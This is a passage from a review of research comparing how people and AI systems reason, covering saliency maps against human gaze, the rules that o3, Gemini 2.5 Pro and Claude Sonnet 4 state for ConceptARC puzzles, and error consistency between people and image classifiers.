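The saliency maps were more similar to people's gaze during explanation than during naming, and most similar to the explorative group's gaze. The corrected RISE came closest to the human maps in all four combinations of task and group, followed by RISE and then Grad-CAM. ResNet-50 was the same throughout, so someone could make it look more or less humanlike by choosing a different human map or saliency method.

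Qi and colleagues suggest that people name an object as soon as they have seen enough, but when they explain, they try to cover everything relevant, as a saliency map does. They attribute RISE's advantage to causality, since RISE shows what happens when part of an image disappears and people like explanations that point to observable causes.

Both suggestions are plausible, but the breadth of the human maps could also explain some of the results. Explorative gaze during explanation produces broad maps, which tend to score well on both cosine similarity and KL divergence. Task order may also have contributed, because people always explained second, when they already knew the photographs and could read the answer on the screen.

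As a control, reported in a footnote, Qi and colleagues compared human-drawn outlines of the objects with the explorative group's gaze during explanation. The outlines matched the gaze better than Grad-CAM did (*t*(159) = 13.28, *p* < .001 for cosine similarity) and about as well as RISE (*t*(159) = 1.66, *p* = .347). Only the corrected RISE did better than the outlines. The outlines contain no information about ResNet-50, so a map can resemble human gaze without revealing anything about the network.

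### Making saliency maps more human

If resembling human attention made a saliency map better, researchers could train the map to do so. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, did this with a method that starts from the same quantities as Grad-CAM. Its eight adjustable numbers control how much to blur the maps and how to weight the positive and negative parts of the gradients and channels. Training sets these numbers to match human attention maps as closely as possible and leaves the network unchanged.

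They also measured faithfulness with two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion gradually covers the most salient areas of an image and measures how quickly the network's confidence in its answer falls. Insertion starts with a black image and adds the most salient areas first. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

The image classification experiment reused Qi and colleagues' gaze data for 144 of the photographs. When people's gaze was treated as a saliency map of the network, it was less faithful than Grad-CAM, which suggests that people and the networks relied on different features. Gaze from the explaining task was more faithful than gaze from the naming task. Training the saliency maps towards human maps raised their correlation with people's gaze during explanation above 0.7, but slightly reduced their faithfulness in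 most cases.

The results were different for object detection, where a system has to find every vehicle in a street scene. People's gaze usually matched what the AI relied on better than existing saliency maps did, although the participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors probably use similar features and that existing methods capture them badly. This may be right, but gaze could match well even if the features differed, because people searching for cars look at them and a detector loses confidence when the cars are removed, whichever of their features it uses.

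Training made the detectors' maps more plausible and, at least by the insertion test, more faithful. For the detector Yolo-v5s, the correlation with human gaze rose from 0.36 to 0.69, but blurring alone raised it to 0.67, so much of the gain apparently came from smoother maps. Across images, more humanlike maps were only slightly more faithful. The correlation by the insertion test was 0.18 for Yolo-v5s and 0.09 for the other detector, and it was not significant for either by the deletion test.

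### Where the maps differ

A single score does not show whether a saliency map misses part of the human region or extends beyond it. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) add two measures to intersection over union. Ground truth coverage, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|, is the share of the human region that the saliency map also marks. Saliency coverage, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|, is the share of the saliency map that lies within the human region. They convert a continuous map into a set of marked pixels by keeping either the values well above average or the few most important patches.

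By combining these measures with whether the answer was right, they arrive at eight categories, which the table illustrates with their examples from photographs.

| Saliency compared with the human region | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Human aligned: almost all of a trailer truck | Confuser: a moped, called a motor scooter |
| Only part of it | Sufficient subset: the tyre of a tractor | Insufficient subset: the faces of dogs in a shopping cart, called whippets |
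| All of it and the surroundings | Context dependent: a streetcar and its tracks | Context confusion: a trailer truck and a field, called a harvester |
| Mostly outside it | Sufficient context: a helmet, for a snowmobile | Distractor: a church behind a moped, called a church |

The categories make it much quicker to find suspicious cases among thousands of images. However, the human region is a box or outline, so "human aligned" means only that the saliency map covers the object. The classifier that sorted circles and squares by colour and the one that sorted them by shape would both qualify. Boggust and colleagues also do not test whether the saliency method is faithful, though other researchers do.

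A dermatologist was shown the categories applied to a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. In some images the network had relied on artefacts that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. After seeing how many such cases there were, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." But the dermatologist was interested rather than worried when the saliency map included skin around a malignant lesion, because cancerous cells can spread beyond the visible edge. In both cases the map extended outside the lesion's outline, and it took medical knowledge to judge whether the network had used a shortcut or may have found something medically relevant.

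### Do more accurate networks look in more human places?

Fel and colleagues found that more accurate networks had saliency maps closer to people's, but only up to a point. They tested 84 networks trained on ImageNet, making the saliency maps from the gradient of each network's output with respect to the pixels and correlating them with the ClickMe maps. Agreement peaked at 38% of the noise ceiling, with DenseNet121, and fell among more accurate networks. ConvNext, the most accurate network in the study, classified 85.8% of images correctly but reached only 22% of the ceiling, the same as BagNet-33, which classified 63% correctly.

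The study also tested the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is the same for every image and is brightest in the middle because photographers tend to put objects there. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this average did.

To improve agreement, Fel and colleagues developed the neural harmoniser, a training method that penalises a network for differences between its saliency map and the human one, as well as for wrong answers. The differences are measured at several levels of detail. Training a vision transformer this way raised its agreement with human maps from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and its accuracy rose by 4%.

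However, a harmonised network's saliency map is weaker evidence than an ordinary network's, because training targeted the map itself. In a more independent test, people and networks had to decide whether a photograph contained an animal when only a certain proportion of the important regions was visible. The harmonised transformer's accuracy rose with that proportion in a more humanlike way than the ordinary transformer's, although nobody had trained it to do so. *Learning to Look* (2025) describes training a network towards maps that a vision-language model generates. This is cheaper than collecting clicks, but the target no longer comes from people.

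*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks, 111 of which recognised objects about as well as people. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Linsley et al. attribute the drop to these networks' use of background textures and other features that people ignore.

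This result extends the earlier finding but does not independently confirm it, because the two studies share some researchers and use the same clicks. Both also rely on gradients with respect to pixels. Qi and colleagues found that the choice of saliency method alone can greatly change the similarity, so another method might rank the networks differently.

A vision-language model's attention weights can also serve as a saliency map. They determine how much the model draws on each part of an image as it writes each word of a caption. Christian and colleagues trained four small captioning models on the same data, pairing each of two image encoders (a convolutional network and a vision transformer) with each of two text decoders (a transformer and an older design called an LSTM). They compared the models' attention weights with the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs. Twenty-two of the people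 described the scene, and 27 said what somebody in it was paying attention to.

The models with LSTM decoders reached 81% to 89% of the human benchmark, and those with transformer decoders reached 47% to 74%. If anything, the comparison favored the transformers, because a transformer decoder has 32 sets of attention weights and the researchers used whichever set matched people best.

But the LSTM models' maps were diffuse and changed little between the two tasks, with a correlation of about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people's maps and 0.35 for the transformers'. The LSTM maps roughly matched where people looked in both tasks. The transformers' maps matched less well, although they changed with the task more than people's did. Diffuseness does not seem to fully explain why the LSTM maps matched better, because they also did so on five other measures and when each model's maps had the amount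 of blur that suited them best.

A model's training matters as well as its design. Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yamamoto and colleagues in which a vision transformer's attention resembled human gaze after it learned from unlabelled images, but not after it learned to classify labelled ones. The evidence from newer models therefore shows no simple trend towards or away from human attention. The captioning models were also built for the experiment and are far smaller than the vision-language models people use every day.

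### Two rules, one map

A map shows which objects mattered but not which of their properties did, so the maps for a person and an AI can match perfectly even when the two used different rules.

If the earlier figure instead contains two red circles, a blue square and a yellow triangle, the person's "same shape" rule and the AI's "same colour" rule both pick out the two red circles. Both maps are then (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The cosine similarity rises from 0.5 to 1, the overlap rises from 1/3 to 1, and the KL divergence falls to practically zero, even though neither solver has changed its rule. Fel and colleagues likewise note that two observers can consider the same regions of a photograph important without using them in the same way.

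Researchers who suspect that one of these two rules is being used can go back to the first figure, where "same shape" and "same colour" pick out different pairs of objects. This does not work for some pairs of rules, such as "the red object is to the left of the blue one" and "the red object is above the blue one", which both concern the same two objects. If a figure contains one red object and one blue one, accurate maps of the two rules would be the same however the objects were arranged. But the answers can differ. If the red object is below and to the left of the blue one, the first rule gives "yes" and the second "no".

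Different maps don't prove that the rules are different, either. Someone looking for two objects of the same shape among four may have to inspect them all, and an eye tracker would also record the glances at the non-matching square and triangle. The people who named a lemon and later explained why it was a lemon looked at the photograph differently in the two tasks, though their idea of what a lemon is had presumably not changed.

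## Do AI models state the same rules as people?

A written rule, unlike a saliency map, can distinguish "same shape" from "same colour" when both rules pick out the same two objects. The most detailed comparison of rules written by people and AI models uses puzzles modelled on François Chollet's 2019 Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet intended the tasks to require only basic notions of objects, number and geometry, which he assumed people are born with or acquire early.

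Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that AI models now exceed human accuracy on the original ARC, where a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on a semi-private set of 100 tasks. These scores do not show which rules the models found, because they depend only on the output grid, and several rules can produce the same grid. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) adds that accuracy does not distinguish finding a rule from applying it, or from memorisation.

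*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an easier set of tasks organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten handmade tasks, and each task has three test grids. Beger and colleagues count every test grid as a task, which makes 30 per concept and 480 in all. The tasks for a concept differ a good deal. For sameness, one task is to keep only the objects that have the same shape, another is to keep lines that run in the same direction, and another depends on whether the two halves of a grid are identical. Moskvichev and colleagues argue that a solver who gets most of these right probably understands sameness in general. That is reasonable, but a solver could also use a separate shortcut for each task, which its written rules might reveal.

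### Three ways to compare written rules

As with Kandinsky Patterns, two ARC rules are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input grid. Nobody can try every grid, so researchers use less direct methods.

In coding, a person reads each rule and judges whether it matches the intended one. A coder will recognise "delete the highest and lowest shapes" as the same rule as "remove the top and bottom objects", but other cases depend on the coder's judgement. Counting the words solvers use takes less judgement. If people write "object" where models write "row" and "value", they may be describing the grids in different terms, although two solvers can also word the same rule differently.

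Researchers can also give the rule to someone who has not seen the examples and check whether that person produces the right grid. This tests whether the rule is complete and works on that grid, but not whether it is the intended rule, since a shortcut that gives the same output would also pass.

### How reliable is the coding?

Beger and colleagues mainly used coding. They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each of which returned a rule and an output grid together. The human rules came from unpublished data from a study of 415 people by Moskvichev and colleagues. Participants solved the tasks on screen and described a solution after getting it right. Beger and colleagues counted only the first attempt for both people and models.

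A rule counted as correct-intended if it fitted all the examples and captured the concept the designers had in mind, as correct-unintended if it fitted them all without capturing that concept, and as incorrect if it did not fit every example. Missing and unclear rules were set aside. A "correct" rule fits the examples, but it can still lead to a wrong answer on the test grid.

One researcher coded each rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the team discussed doubtful cases. To see how much the result depended on the coder, four of them independently coded the same 192 rules. Any two coders agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most rules fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

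*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each labelled 66% of the rules intended, 20% unintended and 14% incorrect, but assigned the labels at random. Their expected agreement would be 0.66² + 0.20² + 0.14² = 0.495. With an observed agreement of 0.848, kappa would be (0.848 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495) = 0.70, the mean kappa that Beger and colleagues report.

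That level of agreement is good enough for comparing overall rates, though the label on any single rule is less certain. Kappa also cannot detect a bias that all the coders share. The coders could probably tell many of the models' rules from people's by their style, and they may have judged rules that read like computer code more harshly.

### One task, four rules

In one ConceptARC task, each example shows several coloured objects, and the output leaves out the highest and the lowest. The table gives shortened versions of the rules that Beger and colleagues report from one person and the three models. The models received the grids as text.

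| Solver | Rule | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove only the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep those in between | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by number of cells, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Incorrect |

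Gemini's "colour number" comes from the text format, which replaces each colour with a digit from 0 to 9. The digits are arbitrary, so a person looking at the coloured grid would have no reason to put green (3) before orange (7). Gemini's rule fitted the examples by coincidence and gave the wrong grid on the test.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another task, the input is a strip of colours, written as digits, and the output is the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest of them. For the strip 1, 2, 3, both rules give 2. For 2, 1, 3, the middle colour is 1, but Claude's rule still gives 2. Both rules gave the same output on the actual test grid, so Claude's answer counted as correct.

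### Right answers from unintended rules

The table shows the main results for models with a medium reasoning budget and the ability to run Python code. The last four columns break down the rules that came with correct grids.

| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
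| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |

With text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Most of the difference came from unintended rules, since o3 and people gave incorrect rules about equally often.

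The 7% figure for people is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of people's rules for correct answers. Leaving these out raises it to about 9%. If people had used an unintended or incorrect rule in all of these cases, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on people making the effort to explain their rules. The sample may also make people look slightly better than they are, because Moskvichev and colleagues had excluded 55 of their 482 original participants for explanations that were empty or made no sense.

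A larger gap in the data is that nobody asked people for a rule when their answer was wrong. Beger and colleagues' percentages imply that o3 stated the intended rule on about 57% of all 480 text items, whether or not its grid was right. The figure for people could be from 54% to 95%, depending on what the missing and unclassified rules would have been. It is probably well above 54%, but the data support a firm comparison only for correct answers.

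People can also score higher than 73.0% on these tasks. Moskvichev and colleagues allowed three attempts at each test grid, and people's accuracy averaged about 91% across the concepts.

Between them, the models could state nearly all the intended rules. Beger and colleagues coded six sets of the models' text answers, and at least one set contained the intended rule for 454 of the 480 items. At least one person gave the intended rule for 476. But a model did not always give the same kind of rule for the same item. When they ran each model three times on 48 items, the rule received the same label all three times on only 54% to 56% of them. The overall rates hardly changed between runs, so they are more informative than any one example, including the four rules for the task above.

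### Where the shortcuts came from

Some unintended rules relied on the digits, as Gemini's did. Others used a visible property that happened to correlate with the intended one. In one task, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. A partly covered shape has cells missing, so it tends to be less dense. Beger and colleagues note that this rule would have worked on all three test grids. It would fail if a sparse shape lay on top of a solid one.

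Tasks with few plausible outputs are especially easy to get right for the wrong reason. In one such task, the answer is a cyan line along either the top or the right-hand side. o3's rule included the line but not what determined its position, so the rule would be right about half the time.

These shortcuts were more common for some concepts than others. For overlapping shapes, 71% of the text rules that fitted the examples were unintended. For "clean up", where the solver has to remove stray cells and restore the objects, the figure was 52%. Beger and colleagues suggest that models use shortcuts for concepts they grasp poorly, and that models lack a strong sense of what counts as an object.

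### Which words people and models use

Word counts seem to support this. Beger and colleagues searched the rules for words about objects, such as "object", "shape" and "line", and words about the grid, such as "cell", "row" and "value". They included only rules that came with correct grids and, for the models, only text answers. People's rules were considerably more likely to contain object words, and the models' rules were more likely to contain grid words. For 13 of the 16 concepts tested, people also used more words specific to the concept.

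But the word lists are crude, and Beger and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. In the task with four rules, Claude wrote "regions", which means much the same as "objects" but is not on the list of object words. Gemini's unintended rule and o3's incorrect rule both contain words on that list. A model can also express an intended rule in technical language. For the strip of colours, o3 wrote that one should return the middle element of the list, and the coders accepted this as the intended rule.

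A bigger problem is that the models read digits arranged in rows, while people looked at coloured pictures. A person given only the digits might also write about rows and values. But the difference in input makes it harder to explain why the models used object words less often in unintended rules than in intended ones, while people did not. The models had the same kind of input in both cases, so the drop is presumably related to the rules themselves.

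### The same puzzles as text and as images

The models were much less accurate when given images instead of text. o3's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 29.2%, Claude's from 55.0% to 6.9%, and Gemini's from 60.4% to 5.8%. o3 depended heavily on Python, which let it analyse the image with computer vision software. Without Python, it scored 5.6%.

The models' rules were better than these scores suggest. With images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the items, Gemini on 23.5% and Claude on 14.4%. o3's accuracy fell by 46 percentage points from text to images, but the share of items on which it stated the intended rule fell by only about 17. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in about half of o3's usable image answers and 77% of Gemini's. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly in the wrong place or gave a colour the wrong digit. Because of such errors, a model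 can work out that it should remove the top and bottom objects and still return the wrong grid.

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overestimates the models' grasp of the intended concepts with text and underestimates it with images. This fits o3 well, but not Claude's text results. Based on their percentages, Claude stated the intended rule on about 57% of the text items, slightly more than the 55.0% for which it produced the right grid. o3 stated the intended rule about as often, although its accuracy was 20 points higher. Some of the Claude grids marked wrong were correct but not in the requested format. Accepting them raises its text accuracy in the version without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%.

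In the text results, people and models did not receive the same input, which weakens the comparison. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had only the digits, and that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had cited high scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the models' rules show this inference is unsafe. The reply is convincing about those claims, but it does not show that people and models would choose different rules if both had the same information.

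The image results allow a fairer comparison with people. About 30% of o3's 140 correct image answers rested on unintended or incorrect rules, so it also took shortcuts when the grids were shown as images instead of digits. But the models still had to write their answers in digits, while people coloured in a grid, and Python could turn the image into numbers. A model that misread an image might also have stated a rule that fit its misreading but looked like a shortcut.

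### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all three that Beger and colleagues tested, and no one seems to have published a comparable coding of the newer models' rules. Beger and colleagues did test whether GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, depended on the digits. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every puzzle the same. In two runs on the public evaluation tasks of the original ARC, accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% with digits to 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, a successor to ARC, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%.

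They take this as a sign that training on ARC tasks has made the model too dependent on the usual format. This is plausible, because a rule about top and bottom objects applies equally well to symbols. However, a language model might also find a string of punctuation marks harder to read as a grid. The test also measured accuracy without examining the rules. It gives researchers a reason to look for number-based rules in newer models, but it does not show how common those rules are.

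Other recent work looks inside the models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) asks whether recent reasoning models internally organise ARC tasks by ConceptARC's concepts, a question that reportedly had not been examined before. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* studies a model that represents each task as a list of trainable numbers, to test whether those numbers capture the rule. Neither approach depends on what a model writes, so the results could differ from those of a comparison of stated rules.

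### What people write when their answer is wrong

*H-ARC* includes the rules people described for wrong answers on the original ARC. In the study, 1,729 people attempted the 800 public tasks, usually five tasks each, with three tries per task. They described their solution in words after the first try, before they knew whether it was right. If it was wrong, they wrote a second description once they solved the task or used their last try, so the data also show how people revised their rules. Researchers could code these descriptions like the ConceptARC rules and compare them with models' rules on the same tasks.

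The quality of the descriptions probably varies. People could earn a one-dollar bonus for solving a randomly chosen task and describing it adequately, but any relevant description of at least one complete sentence counted as adequate.

According to Beger and colleagues, LeGris and colleagues analysed people's rules in a 2025 publication by training a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns which words are typical of each category, to predict which task a description belonged to. They found that people did use the expected concepts of objects, geometry and number, which supports Chollet's assumption about what people bring to the tasks. But recognising the task is much easier than judging the rule. "Remove the top object and keep the bottom one" and "remove the bottom object and keep the top one" contain the same words, so a classifier that ignores word order could not distinguish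 them.

### Rules that another person can carry out

In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) used a two-player game to test people's descriptions of 400 ARC tasks. One player, the describer, saw the examples and wrote down what to expect in the input, how big the output should be and how to make it. The researchers also asked describers to solve the task themselves, to check that they had understood it. The other player, the builder, received the description and a new input grid, without the examples, and tried to produce the output.

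For 354 of the tasks, or 88%, at least one description led a builder to the right grid. Across individual attempts, builders got the right grid only about half the time. Describers could also read earlier descriptions that had passed the check, so they did not always work out the wording on their own. The 88% therefore shows that people can put most ARC rules into words, but not that a typical person does so on a typical attempt.

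The successful descriptions contained much more than a rule. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases by hand and found that describers gave instructions no more often than they told the builder which ideas were relevant or offered a way to check the result. Describers also often repeated an instruction in different words. About half of the phrases mentioned objects, and three-quarters of those gave the objects' position relative to something else.

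The contrast with ConceptARC may be partly due to who the descriptions were for. Describers knew that a stranger had to rely on their words and that each success would earn them a bonus. People in the ConceptARC study were asked for a description after solving the task, which may help explain why so many of their rules were too unclear to classify. Models' rules might also change if they wrote for a builder.

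Following the models' rules would reveal some, but not all, of the shortcuts described above. A builder who followed Gemini's rule correctly would remove the wrong objects, although he would first need a list of the colour numbers. Claude's rule for the strip of colours would produce the right grid on the test, so following it would not reveal the shortcut.

### Could a language model do the coding?

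Beger and colleagues coded thousands of rules by hand and say that this would be hard for larger data sets. They know of no objective or automatic method, and call reliable AI judges an important goal. Wüst and colleagues already used GPT-4o as a judge for Bongard problems.

Beger and colleagues have published the rules with their labels, so one could test a language model as a coder by having it label the same rules and calculating kappa between the model and the human coders. The natural benchmark would be the human coders' mean kappa of 0.70. The model should also be about equally accurate on rules from people and rules from AI systems, because a coder that was too lenient towards one group would distort the comparison between them.

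If somebody translates a rule into code, a program can check whether it fits the examples, so that part of the job does not require judgement. Acquaviva and colleagues had little success with automatic translation. Their system solved at most one of 183 test tasks from people's descriptions alone, compared with 18 from the examples alone and up to 22 from both. It had only 103 basic operations and tended to treat comments and checks as instructions. Today's language models are far better at writing code, but they might correct a faulty rule while translating it, which would hide the error.

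A program could check whether a rule is the intended one by running both rules on new grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* describes a generator of ConceptARC tasks and an earlier project, RE-ARC, which generates new pairs of grids for all 400 of ARC's original training tasks. Moskvichev and colleagues had doubted that anyone could produce interesting variations on a concept automatically. Telling two known rules apart is easier because it only takes a new grid for the same task, and for the strip of colours, swapping two colours is enough.

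This method would not always match the human coders' judgments. One task is to extract a single copy of a repeated pattern. o3's rule was to delete the most common colour, find the shortest repeating block in each row, and then do the same for the list of rows. Beger and colleagues coded this as unintended because it has nothing to do with the concept of an object. If the rule gave the right output on every possible grid, a program would classify it as equivalent to the intended rule, and Millière and Rathkopf would presumably not consider it a lack of competence. The "unintended" category combines two questions, whether a rule carries over to new cases and whether a person would think of the task that way. A language model could help with both, but researchers would have to ask it about each one separately.

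## Do people and algorithms make the same errors and depend on the same features?

Behaviour can show whether two solvers use the same rule without either having to state it. If a person and a network both sort figures by shape, they should have trouble with the same items, such as squares with heavily rounded corners, and a change of colour should affect neither. Researchers can check both predictions from the answers alone, so the results don't depend on how well people explain their reasons or on whether a coder treats "regions" as a synonym for "objects".

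### Counting shared errors

Two solvers who are usually right will agree on most items even if they have nothing else in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Beger and colleagues calculated for their coders, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

*κ* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp), where *c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

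Here *c*obs is the share of items on which both solvers are right or both are wrong. *c*exp is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated, given their accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂.

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 figures right. By chance, both would be right on 64 figures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on four (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 74%, *κ* is 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19. Both are then wrong on seven figures, compared with four expected by chance and 20 if they made exactly the same errors.

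*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that *κ* has a simple interpretation when the person and the network are equally accurate. A *κ* of 0.19 is what one would expect if the network copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 19% of items and answered the rest independently.

*κ* is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If the person gets 95 of 100 figures right and the network 80, they must disagree on at least 15, so *κ* cannot exceed 0.35 even if the network also fails on all five of the person's errors. If one solver makes no errors, *κ* is 0 however many the other makes. The classifier that sorted circles and squares by colour would therefore have a *κ* of 0 with the person who sorted by shape, as if their errors were unrelated, even though the classifier's errors on blue circles and red squares clearly point to a different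 rule.

Error consistency is useful only on tasks hard enough for people to make mistakes. Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for around 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%, with at least 1,000 trials per solver.

### People and networks on the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks trained on ImageNet with people who saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. In the largest experiment, ten people each classified 1,280 cue-conflict images, in which one object has the texture of another.

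| Pair of solvers | *κ* on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a network modelled on the brain, with feedback connections. Its designers had presented it as the best available model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. It made almost the same errors as the ordinary ResNet-50, and its errors were no closer to people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The networks were also more consistent with one another than people were, even when the networks had quite different designs.

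More accurate networks made errors that were more humanlike on silhouettes but less humanlike on unaltered photographs. On the cue-conflict images and line drawings, more accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the people and networks were very likely using different strategies. They argue that a shared strategy requires similar errors, but that similar errors don't prove a shared strategy, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. The requirement holds only if the errors are systematic. Two people who both sort by shape and occasionally press the wrong button would have a *κ* near 0. Here, the value of 0.331 shows that people's errors were partly systematic, so a network using their strategy should have shared more of them.

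Differences in accuracy probably explain some of the gap. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which limits *κ* to about 0.56 for a typical person and network. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a network, so one would expect their *κ* to be higher anyway.

Klein and colleagues also checked how precise *κ* values are by re-analysing a 2021 study in which Geirhos and others tested 52 networks, and typically four to six people, on photographs with 17 kinds of distortion. They repeatedly resampled the recorded trials and recalculated *κ*. The difference between people and networks held up, but no network could be reliably separated from its neighbours in the ranking. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval for a single *κ* is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the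 2021 data. The small differences between AlexNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S in the table are therefore probably not worth interpreting, but the difference between 0.07 and 0.71 is.

The network closest to people in the re-analysis was a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method for learning to match images with their captions. It also came first on the same human data in Brain-Score, a public ranking of brain-like networks. Any of the top ten on that data could have been second. The 52 networks in the re-analysis date from 2021 or earlier, so the gap between networks and people may have changed since then, but comparable values for recent vision-language models are hard to find.

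### Some items are simply harder

The main weakness of error consistency is that solvers with different processes can fail on the same items because those items are hard for everyone. A blurred or half-hidden shape is difficult whether a solver uses its outline, area or number of corners.

The effect can be large. Suppose half of the figures are easy and half are hard, and two solvers with unrelated methods each get every easy figure right and 60% of the hard ones. Each is 80% accurate overall. They agree on all the easy figures and, by chance, on 52% of the hard ones (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 76% overall. This gives a *κ* of 0.25, higher than the 0.19 in the earlier example, even though their errors on the hard figures are independent. A low *κ* is therefore easier to interpret than a high one, provided that the accuracies are similar and people agree among themselves.

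*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.75 between the accuracy of people and vision-language models across a set of geometric concepts. But as the concepts became more complex, people took longer while the models became less accurate, and people's response times correlated with the models' accuracy at −0.73. The paper's explanation is that people handle complexity by working through an image step by step, which the models do poorly. If so, the correlation in accuracy doesn't show that people and models use the same process.

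On a controlled task, researchers can reduce the problem by calculating *κ* separately for figures of the same difficulty. In the example, *κ* among the hard figures alone would be 0. Researchers can also compare the wrong answers themselves, since error consistency counts two solvers as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a clock.

### Hiding features and changing them

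Errors show that two solvers differ, but not which features they depend on. Researchers can identify those features by hiding parts of an image and seeing when accuracy drops. Bubbles, a method that Gosselin and Schyns published in 2001, covers a picture except for a few randomly placed patches and asks the viewer to classify it. After many trials, researchers calculate how often the viewer was right when each part was visible. The parts with the highest scores support correct answers. RISE, the saliency method, tests networks in much the same way, so researchers can run nearly the same test on people and networks.

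Showing solvers only part of a figure can reveal that they depend on different features, without asking either for an explanation. For example, a person and a network might both accept a figure with a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a yellow triangle, the person because two objects have the same shape and the network because two have the same colour. Two of the four objects can be shown in six ways. If the person says yes only when she sees two objects of the same shape, she is right only in the display with both circles. Each circle appears in three displays, so it scores 1/3, and the square and the triangle score 0. If the network says yes only when it sees two objects of the same colour, the red circle and the red square score 1/3 and the others score 0.

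The result depends on how much each display reveals. If each display had revealed only one object at a time, neither solver would have seen a matching pair, and every score would have been 0. Like a saliency map, Bubbles can also fail to distinguish the two solvers. If the figure had contained two red circles instead, their scores would have been identical.

In 2016, Ullman and colleagues searched systematically for minimal recognisable images, which are crops that most people can recognise but would fail on if they were any smaller or blurrier. Comparing each crop with the slightly smaller or blurrier version shows which detail people needed. Machines lost much less accuracy than people between the two versions, but a machine that was already doing badly would have little accuracy to lose. Funke and colleagues also found a sharp drop for a network when they chose the crops to suit it. Checking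 whether people and machines need the same detail would be more informative than comparing the size of their drops in accuracy.

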